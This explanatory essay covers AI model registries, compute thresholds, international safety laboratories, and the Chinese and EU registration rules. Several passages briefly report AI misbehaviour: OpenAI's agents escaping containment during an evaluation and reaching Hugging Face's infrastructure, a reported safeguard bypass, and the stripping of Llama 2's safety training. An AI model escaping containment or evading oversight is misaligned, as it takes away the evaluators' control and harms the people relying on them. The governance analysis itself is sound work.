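# Model registries and international AI safety laboratories as means of setting global standards

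## What global AI standards are and who makes them

Global AI standards are agreed specifications for how people build, test, describe and manage artificial intelligence systems, written to apply in many countries. Some already exist, mostly for vocabulary and risk management. For the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, states have agreed on principles more often than on tests or limits. Proposals to change that often include a model registry and an international safety laboratory. A model registry is an official database of the most capable models, their developers and safety-relevant facts about them. An international safety laboratory would test those models on behalf of many states, which would accept its findings. Memoranda, declarations and treaties would link the laboratory's findings to what developers do.

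The case for doing this internationally starts from the ease with which AI services cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argued that a state which regulates only its own developers remains exposed to accidents and misuse that begin elsewhere, and that clashing national rules can also keep useful systems out of a country. One government's decision can reach users everywhere, too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a reported safeguard bypass. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

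### Frontier models, compute thresholds and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Some writers use the term more narrowly. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper from a research organisation on AI governance, reserves it for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) with capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety and global security, such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Officials can usually tell from published results whether a model is near the top of the field, but they have to test it to learn whether it is dangerous, so they cannot use the narrower definition to decide which models to test.

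Training computation offers a way round this, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which some duty applies. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the 10²⁵ line in the Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*. The think tank chose this number to mark the point beyond which nobody yet knew what models could do, and wanted governments to raise it as they came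 to consider models of that size safe.

Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. Part of that fall can come from cheaper chips, which don't change the FLOP count. Where it comes from better algorithms, a later model can match an earlier one's abilities while staying under a compute threshold. A threshold is therefore useful as a first filter for deciding whom to ask questions, but it is a rather poor measure of danger.

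An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. To test hacking ability, evaluators might give a model a practice computer network, a set of tools and a fixed number of attempts, and count how often it breaks in. They could use the same network to check whether the model attacks machines outside the exercise, or whether the developer's safeguards prevent it from hacking. A standard for evaluations may need to cover how evaluators confine a model as well as how they score it, because models can escape during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out sequences of actions with little supervision) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

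### Technical and regulatory standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls a standard "a formula that describes the best way of doing something". That covers a lot of ground, and Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, borrows a taxonomy with five types:

- terminology, so that two laboratories mean the same thing by the same word
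- process and management, such as how a company assesses risk or responds to an incident
- measurement
- product testing and performance
- interfaces and networking, so that systems can work together

Fort found in 2024 that standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and had recently turned to management. Standards for measurement and testing, which matter most to a laboratory, were less developed.

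All of these are technical standards, meaning that they specify how to do or measure something, whereas a regulatory standard specifies what is allowed. In the hacking exercise, a technical standard would fix the network, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. A regulatory standard might forbid the release of any model that breaks in more than once in ten attempts. Engineers can settle the technical details largely by finding out which tests give stable results. The one-in-ten limit is a judgement about acceptable risk and must be set by somebody with authority over the people it affects. Biometric Update makes a similar division for AI agents: standards can define what evidence an agent must leave behind, while governments decide who must comply, who inspects and what penalties follow.

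Technical standards are hard to separate in practice from judgments about acceptable risk. Fort includes safety thresholds for frontier models among the standards that government testing institutes could develop together. An institute that writes such a threshold into a testing document is judging how much risk is acceptable, even if the document presents the number as a technical parameter.

### How the standards bodies work

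ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies made up of national delegations with equal votes. They handle AI through a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. A member proposes a project, and if enough others approve it, experts draft a text that the delegations discuss, amend and vote on. Under ISO's rules, a draft international standard passes when two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The subcommittee has published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management.

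Fort regards ISO and IEC as the most established makers of AI standards, but lists several weaknesses. They respond to proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda. They are slow, typically revising a standard every five years, though a committee can reopen one sooner. ChatGPT is less than five years old as of autumn 2026. They also charge for most of their standards, even though everyone is supposed to follow them.

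The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is part of the United Nations system and has governments as members. Its study groups write technical standards called Recommendations. Fort thought it less promising than ISO and IEC because its politics complicate the work and because critics saw its procedures as too lax, which had led some major US companies to drop out. The ITU's work on AI agents has since grown. In July 2026 it launched a group on trust and identity for AI agents with the backing of 54 governments, and its security study group went from eight work items on such agents to 25 in a year. Of the 42 state delegations at that study group's June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank, Biometric Update reports. The attendance figures address the concern about who is represented, but it remains unclear whether the leading developers will use the ITU's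 standards.

ISO, IEC and ITU standards are voluntary by default. Compliance usually becomes mandatory through a law that refers to the standard. In the European Union, for example, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. A contract can also make a standard binding. A health ministry that buys an AI service can require the supplier to meet a named testing standard, and can refuse payment or sue if the supplier falls short. A contract binds only its parties, whereas a law binds everyone in its jurisdiction. Neither automatically binds a developer abroad who sells nothing in that jurisdiction.

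### National, intergovernmental and supranational bodies

A national body gets its powers from one state. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models for the British government, and other countries are free to ignore its findings. States set up an intergovernmental body together, and its powers over each member depend on that member's consent. The example that AI proposals cite most readily is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under agreements with the states concerned. A supranational body can bind its members without each one's consent to every decision. In many fields, the European Union can adopt a law by majority vote, and the law then applies even in member states that voted against it.

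ISO and IEC fit none of these descriptions because they are non-governmental. The distinction matters because people often call a body "international" without saying what powers it has. For example, a laboratory could have staff from fifty countries and still need each government's permission to open a file.

Deciding who should write the standards is also difficult. Fort compares three groups that might write frontier standards: the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a group built around the United States and China, and a globally inclusive group. She rates the first high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and the global group low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. She rates the group with both great powers in the middle on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise. These ratings are her own judgement rather than measurements, but the trade-off between speed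 and breadth is plausible. That trade-off also suggests using different groups for different standards, such as a small group for safety thresholds and the United States and China together for incident response plans.

The existing bodies mostly have no way to check compliance. In a 2023 survey of the field, Ho and colleagues distinguished between setting standards, helping put them into practice, and monitoring compliance. They found early work on setting standards at ISO and IEC, but little support, oversight or certification.

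### From Bletchley to the autumn of 2026

Governments have discussed frontier AI mainly at a series of summits, each with a different host:

- November 2023, Bletchley Park, England: 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- May 2024, Seoul: ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration. The summit also produced the proposal for an international network of safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that evaluate frontier models.
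- February 2025, Paris: the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.
- February 2026, New Delhi: India hosted the AI Impact Summit.

The United Nations set up its own process for AI governance, which Stokel-Walker recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The Secretary-General convened an advisory body in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly established a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. After the first Dialogue, in Geneva, an essay for the Atlantic Council argued that guidance was being produced faster than it was being implemented, and that nobody had settled who was responsible for making trust in AI work in practice.

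On 21 September 2026, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call does not create an agency or set thresholds. Two days later, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 26 September, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention.

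CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists asked on 13 October for a body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents. On 9 November governments and companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which includes plans for a common evaluation framework and a public repository of results. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral risk management framework "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

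### The argument in five premises

Behind most of these proposals lies an argument that their supporters seldom write out in full. Its conclusion is that model registries and international safety laboratories, joined by agreements between states, can set standards that frontier developers around the world follow. It needs five premises:

1. The relevant models can be listed.
2. They can be tested against a common yardstick.
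3. States will agree to use the results.
4. Breaches can be made costly.
5. The states that matter will take part.

The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. A model missing from the list never reaches the laboratory. Without a common measure, the same model could pass in Tokyo and fail in Brussels. If states ignore the laboratory's results, its reports have little effect. If a breach carries no penalty, a developer under commercial pressure always has a reason to commit one. And a standard that omits a country with leading developers leaves out some of the developers it most needs to cover. The fifth premise is already in doubt because the United States and China did not sign the September call, and President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI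 safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

An argument that depends on five premises can look stronger than it is. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The real premises are not independent, and nobody has good estimates of their probabilities. A reliable common test would make it easier for states to accept one another's results, so progress on the second premise makes the third more likely. The fourth and fifth may conflict, because a government that expects severe penalties for a breach has one more reason not to join.

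## What a model registry is and how it would work

Listing the relevant models, the first of the five premises, requires an official registry and an authority that can demand entries. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed both in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They observed that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models, and that each company could only guess what its competitors were building.

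Under their plan, governments would open national registries for large generative models (those that produce text, images or code) slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would have to confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and data files. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. The authors thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow it to start without new legislation.

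They expected most developers who registered to mean no harm. Part of the benefit would come from those who refused, since evading such a light requirement would give law enforcement a reason to look more closely. For that to work, the authorities would need another way to learn that the developer exists.

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) later described the purpose of a registry as "legibility", James Scott's term for what a state must be able to see in order to govern. Her examples include surnames, land maps and vehicle identification numbers. She explains that the GPT-4 threshold marked the limit of what governments knew, not an estimate of where danger begins. A registry could therefore serve its purpose even if every model in it were harmless.

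### Which models qualify

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield as a co-author and Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. As an example of suitable thresholds, they proposed that a model should qualify if it meets any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token
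- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field or somebody has shown that it makes dangerous work in such a field easier

The high-risk fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication and self-improvement (a model's ability to copy itself onto other machines or increase its own capabilities). The numerical thresholds are meant to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. They are based on active parameters because some models use only a small share of their parameters at any one moment and can perform worse than smaller models that use all of theirs.

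Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act but below the 10²⁶ in the McKernon design. The model also has too few parameters and too little training data to qualify on those grounds. However, McKernon and colleagues also count post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If post-training takes another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the developer has to register. Two countries with the same threshold could therefore disagree about whether this model must be registered if only one counted post-training.

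McKernon and colleagues would accept a compute figure within 10 per cent of an independent assessment. A developer whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁶ could therefore report 9.9 × 10²⁵ and appear to fall below the registration threshold. A registry would need a rule that the margin applies only to the figure in an entry, not to whether a developer must file one.

### When developers register and update

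Developers would register a model before the public can use it, either directly or through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). Some industries face oversight much earlier. American drug companies register a new drug before clinical trials, and nuclear plants undergo review from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues think that governments should eventually see AI models during development as well. They chose deployment for now because developers would not know a model's final compute or capabilities earlier, which would make entries less reliable, and because many experimental models never reach the public.

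Developers also release models in many versions. GPT-3 comprised eight models at publication, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and has since grown to at least fifty. To avoid requiring a full entry for each, McKernon and colleagues propose registering similar models together, as the US Food and Drug Administration allows for different strengths of the same medicine. A developer could group similar models into a family and report in full only on the most capable member in each dimension, such as size, compute or training data. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous maximum by 20 per cent. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. A version deployed more than two years after the first registration would start a new family, because better algorithms can make a newer model much more capable than an old one of the same size.

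The 20 per cent rule has a gap if officials take "previous maximum" to reset with each new version. A developer could then release five versions in a row, each with 15 per cent more compute than the last, and double the compute without filing another full entry (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). Measuring growth from the last full entry would prevent this. McKernon and colleagues address a related trick, in which a developer puts all its models into one family to save paperwork. Every model in a family would have to meet the requirements for its most capable member, so adding a small harmless model to a dangerous family would subject the small model to the same security duties.

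Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year even if they had released nothing new, because a company might weaken the security around an old model, or open it to new users, without changing the model. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would put constant pressure on developers and yield little extra information. They feared that annual reports would be out of date by the end of the year.

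### What an entry contains

| Field | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact; the model's name, status and release date |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights (parameters), training data or code |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 per cent, and average active parameters |
| Compute | FLOP for training and post-training, to within 10 per cent |
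| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and types of data from a fixed list, such as text, labelled images of people or genetic data |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations, and types of input and output |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and whether the model runs on the developer's premises or on a named cloud service |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and code |
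| Evaluations | The types, methods and results of the tests that the developer has run |
| Functions | Main purposes in plain language, and major alternative uses found during development |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators tracked after release, the levels that trigger a response, and what the response is |

McKernon and colleagues deliberately left some useful information out of their proposed registry. Developers would not have to give the sources or copyright status of their training data, because companies would resist and might delay the registry. Developers also would not give the locations of data centres, because these could become targets for sabotage.

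The evaluations field is the most disappointing one for an international laboratory. The proposal makes no test compulsory, on the grounds that the science of evaluation was too immature in 2024. A developer who had never checked whether its model helps with biological weapons could leave that part blank and still file a complete entry. Officials would also struggle to compare two developers who had run different tests. A laboratory could learn from the entries which models exist and whom to call about them, but it would have to do most of the measuring itself.

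Only approved officials would see a full entry. The public could search for a model and learn whether its developer had registered it, and developers could display a digital certificate, much as websites prove their identity to browsers. The proposal's main reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and to keep test results from people who could use them to misuse a model. Another stated reason, that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would attract less public scrutiny, is a rather poor argument for a public institution.

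A registry can publish its rules while keeping its entries secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticised a US arrangement under which developers give officials access to models for up to thirty days before release, with no published criteria. She recommended publishing the thresholds while keeping the tests classified, as export controls have done with the strength of encryption. Developers and their customers both need to know a registry's thresholds because they have duties that depend on them.

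### The buyers' duty and fines

The main sanction would work through a developer's customers. A business that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, and would face a fine for using an unregistered one. Employers in many countries already have to check that new employees may legally work there, and banks have to verify their customers' identities. McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work best between businesses, and see little point in prosecuting every private person who uses a chatbot. If phone makers, search engines and software companies avoided unregistered models, developers who didn't register would lose important customers, and the government would not need a large force of inspectors.

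A business that can't find a model in the registry won't know whether the model is unlawful or too small to need registration. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to solve this by guaranteeing in contracts with large customers that their models are either registered or below the thresholds. They would give businesses 6 to 12 months to learn the rules. The duty to register would also apply to foreign developers who wanted to sell in the country.

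Hadfield also sees the buyers' duty as a possible "off-switch". If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the affected registrations, and businesses would have to stop using those models. A check at purchase would miss a later suspension. Hadfield suggests that customers' software might have to verify a model's status every time it calls the model through an API. Suspension would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, as happened when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026.

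Fines on developers come second. McKernon and colleagues suggest either a share of annual turnover or a fixed daily amount, with higher penalties for serious or repeated breaches. They prefer a share of turnover because a fixed sum that a large company would barely notice could ruin an academic team. They don't set a rate, but cite the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global turnover. At 2 per cent, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $400 million. It would probably lose more if its business customers left, so it makes sense to rely mainly on the buyers' duty where a model has them.

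The government can also make registration a condition of its own purchases. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US administration to withhold contracts from companies whose models fail a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. That condition is much stricter than requiring registration, because a company can register a model that would fail the review.

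### Licences, incident registries and other records

Registration lets a developer go ahead once it has filed an entry, whereas licensing makes it wait for an authority's approval. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes two recent proposals for licensing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that developers first submit frontier models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

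Hadfield's off-switch, the power to suspend a registration, narrows the difference between a registry and a licensing system. If officials can suspend a registration only because an entry is false or out of date, the system is still a registry. If they can suspend it because the model is dangerous, registration works like a licence that everyone receives automatically and may lose later. A legislature would have to choose which power to grant, and companies would have good reason to ask which it had chosen.

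The scientists who called for an international body in October 2026 wanted a registry of security incidents, which would record events but would not by itself show which models exist. The FDA keeps both a list of medical devices and a separate database of reported harms. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended similar reporting of harms for AI in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, because even a perfectly designed safety policy cannot prevent every harm. McKernon and colleagues would link the two kinds of record so that officials could trace an incident to a registered model and find out who is responsible for it.

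A model card is a developer's description of its own model, usually written for the public. The developer generally decides what to include. A published list of test results, such as the repository planned in the Paris Call, helps people compare models, but it may leave out who is responsible for a model or how the developer protects the model's weights.

Some scholars also want registries for AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) asked what legal infrastructure agents would need to behave well in markets, and Hadfield's 2026 article proposes registration as part of the answer. With registration, a supplier cheated by an agent could find out whom to sue, just as a company's registration provides an address for legal papers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's two-tier version. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration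 also records its function, the person responsible for deploying it, its data permissions and its degree of autonomy, and offers legal protections as an incentive to register. An agent registry would probably be much larger than a model registry, because thousands of agents can run on one model.

### How a registry could carry standards

McKernon and colleagues advise governments not to attach mandatory standards or licences to the registry. They argue that such rules work in mature industries, where people understand the risks and know how to reduce them, and that AI has not reached that stage. Officials could therefore punish a developer for failing to register or for lying, but for very little else. A developer that truthfully reported that its model helps amateurs make nerve gas would have met every duty under the registry, though other laws might forbid the model's release.

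The registration form itself would still spread some technical standards. Developers would have to agree on which operations to count when they fill in the compute field, and on what a token is when they fill in the data field. Officials could also ask how many attempts a model had at each evaluation task and which tools it could use, which would give developers a reason to record these details in the same way even if no test were compulsory. For security, McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments choose one framework for describing how well a company protects its model, and they mention RAND's security levels for model weights as a candidate.

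Mutual recognition could spread the format to other countries. McKernon and colleagues describe a version in which registering in one country would satisfy the reporting duty in another, and several countries might eventually share a single registry. Recognition would be simple if both governments only wanted to know that a developer had registered, but much harder if the second wanted to read an entry that the first had promised to keep confidential. The governments would then need an agreement about access and a secure way to send the files. Similar questions arise within the United States. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential AI safety reports among the states.

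A registry would have its strongest effect through later laws that refer to its entries. A parliament could require an outside evaluation for every registered open-weight model, or stronger security for every model above a certain compute threshold. Officials would already know which developers to contact. McKernon and colleagues list audits, licensing, impact assessments and limits on access among the rules a registry could support.

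A developer has little reason to lie in a registry entry that has no consequences, but if reporting compute above a threshold triggers an expensive audit, the developer gains by reporting a lower figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, US and British arrangements it compares all relied on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical check. A registry used to apply standards therefore needs much better checking than one that only collects information.

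### Hard cases

Suppose a small company downloads a registered open-weight model that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it (trains it further) with 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth as much. McKernon and colleagues want the compute figure for a deployed model to include both the initial training and the fine-tuning. Taken literally, this rule puts the copy above the registration threshold, so thousands of small companies might have to file full entries. If only the added compute counted, none of them would have to register, even if they had removed the model's safety training. Researchers have easily done this to Meta's Llama 2, so the amount of added compute is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

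*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares other ways to decide when a modified copy of a model should bring new regulatory duties. A regulator could cover models fine-tuned on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This would target some of the riskier changes, but it would miss other kinds of modification, and dangerous biology is hard to distinguish from ordinary biology. A regulator could instead ask how much extra training compute would have improved the original model by the same amount. This comes closer to measuring capability, but nobody can calculate it until the developer has finished and tested the copy. For a registry, a short entry naming the original model, the company and the purpose of the change might be enough, since the registry's main aim is to show who is responsible.

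Businesses that download an open-weight model for their own use have no seller to guarantee that it is registered, and Hadfield leaves open whether they should have to check. She notes that open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and therefore not frontier models under her definition. That argument looks dated, since by July 2026 TechCentral was describing two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, as close to frontier capabilities. Zhipu's founder was also arguing that broad access is a source of security.

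Under the McKernon design, a developer never has to register a model that it keeps for its own staff. The buyers' duty doesn't cover such a model either, because it has no buyer. This is a large gap in a scheme originally meant to show who was training the most advanced models. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can cause harm before release, through loss of control during testing or theft of its weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation.

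Companies can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose such use. A registry could cover internal models if the duty to register began during training. Developers have to allocate compute well in advance, and a recital to the EU AI Act, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), notes that they can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold. The first entry could give only the developer's name, the planned compute and the security measures, with the rest to follow before release. Finding models that developers hide is a separate problem.

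In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on data generated by a large "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. If a student with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters trains on 2 × 10¹² tokens generated by the model from the earlier example, its training takes about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating text takes roughly a third as much compute per parameter and token as training does, so the teacher uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together, these come to less than a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

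But the student is above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, so it would qualify if its training data came mainly from a high-risk field or if someone showed that it made harmful acts such as cyberattacks easier. A distilled model with dangerous abilities could therefore escape registration until someone tested it. If developers had to name the teacher of any distilled model, officials would at least know which models to check first.

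### Objections and replies

The most obvious worry is leaks, since a registry would gather competing companies' secrets in one place, together with test results that could help people misuse their models. McKernon and colleagues propose limiting what the registry collects. Developers would never hand over their weights, and they would describe the architecture too broadly for anyone to copy it. McKernon and colleagues admit that governments don't always keep secrets well, and cite a 2015 breach that exposed 22.1 million records at the US Office of Personnel Management. Limiting the contents therefore seems more reliable than relying on promises about security, but the test results would still be valuable to an attacker.

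Companies may also object to the work of registering. McKernon and colleagues reply that developers would mostly report what they already know, and that only a handful of companies could build frontier models in 2024. This is persuasive for parameters and compute, but less so for security, where a small company might have to hire specialists to describe its measures within a formal framework. McKernon and colleagues themselves warn against overburdening smaller organisations. If countries recognised each other's registrations, companies that sell in many of them would have less work to do.

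Another objection is that registration is the first step towards heavier rules. McKernon and colleagues say that their registry "is not intended as a 'foot in the door' for excessive regulation". Yet the same work lists licensing, compulsory audits and mandatory off-switches among the things a registry would make possible, and Hadfield hopes a registry will be the "seed crystal" for any regulatory agencies that prove necessary. A registry does make heavier regulation easier. The better reply to the objection is that governments may regulate anyway, and would do it less clumsily if they knew what the models could do. Someone who opposes all regulation of frontier models has little reason to accept that reply.

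The thresholds attract the most technical criticism. By estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight to nine months, so newer models keep falling below a fixed threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can improve a model's results by giving it more computation per answer without raising the training figure.

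McKernon and colleagues reply that their proposal uses several thresholds at once, that officials should keep revising them, and that capability tests should replace or supplement them once the tests are good enough. Bommasani and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to plan to update the thresholds and to replace the metrics themselves. Some proposals already use other measures. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Those figures are easier to audit than FLOP, but they identify companies, so a registry would still need a rule for which of a company's models to list.

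*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. This would cover a distilled model that performed well enough, however little compute went into it. But developers couldn't be sure whether they had to register a model until they had trained and tested it, and the answer might change whenever a competitor released a better one.

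## Registration duties already in law

Governments have started keeping records of AI without agreeing on which models matter. By the end of October 2026, providers had completed filings for more than a thousand generative AI services in China. Developers have to tell the European Commission about their largest models, and New York has opened a registration portal for large developers. China lists services, the EU lists models and New York lists companies, so the records are hard to combine.

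### China's algorithm registry

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, runs two records that are easy to confuse. The older, the algorithm registry, began in March 2022 with software that recommends videos, news and products. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives an English text of the rules. The rules cover services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, roughly those that can shape what many people think or bring them together to act.

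A provider has to submit its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish within ten working days after launch, so release doesn't depend on the filing. If the papers are complete, officials must accept them within 30 working days and publish a filing number, which the provider displays in its app or on its website. The provider also has to report changes within ten working days and, if it ends the service, cancel the entry within twenty.

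Fines for not filing range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) and apply only if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Officials can also temporarily stop the service from updating its information, which would probably hurt a news app far more than the fine. They can cancel a filing based on false material.

Rules on synthetic media extended the registry in January 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of China's AI regulations (解, 任 and 周, 2026), these rules cover generated text, speech, music and images, and companies that only supply the technology may also have to file.

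### China's filing for generative AI services

The second record stems from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023 and are available in English from AGORA. They require providers of generative services with the same kind of public influence to carry out a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. The regulator now runs a national filing (*bei'an*) for these services and a local registration (*dengji*) for apps that only call a model that has already been filed.

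According to Mondaq's guide for companies, *企业AI备案了吗*, a national filing usually explains where the model came from, what data went into it, what it can do, and how the provider controls content and other risks. A local registration is lighter and mainly identifies who runs the app, which model it calls, and who handles safety.

The 2023 rules set no filing deadline of their own and refer providers to the 2022 rules, which allow ten working days after launch. In practice, companies have to file before launch. The Mondaq guide describes both filing and registration as steps to complete before launch, which brings the system close to licensing. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, officials can suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

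The guide describes a company that added a question-answering feature to its product through the API of a filed model and assumed that the model's filing covered the feature. Local officials disagreed and told the company to complete its own procedure. Writing prompts or connecting a database normally leaves an app in the local category. A company that trains the model substantially and ends up controlling a model of its own may need a national filing instead. No published rule defines how much training that takes, so China has not solved the fine-tuning problem either.

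China's generative AI registry is growing quickly. It held 748 services and 435 apps at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 services and 955 apps by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It added 497 services in those ten months, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. The registry also includes foreign companies. Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) lists Apple Intelligence among seven phone-based services that had completed their filing by July.

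Officials enforce these duties. A campaign that began in April 2026 included unfiled models among its first targets, and its opening phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI websites, apps and agents. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many providers had skipped a filing. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* reports that Huawei's app store now checks apps for filings. This is close to the buyers' duty that McKernon and colleagues proposed, except that the store checks for its customers. Apps already on the market must also display the name and number of the model they use, so anyone can make the same check.

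The Chinese system is a poor record of frontier models, though. It has no compute threshold, so a modest customer-service chatbot can need the same kind of filing as one of the country's best models. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company could keep its most capable model in-house and never file. Convergence Analysis (2024), a review of AI regulation, concluded that the registry was primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. That explains why the duty to file depends on influence over the public, which matters far more for this purpose than training compute does.

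### The European Union's two records

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. Since August 2025, Article 52 has required the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before its release.

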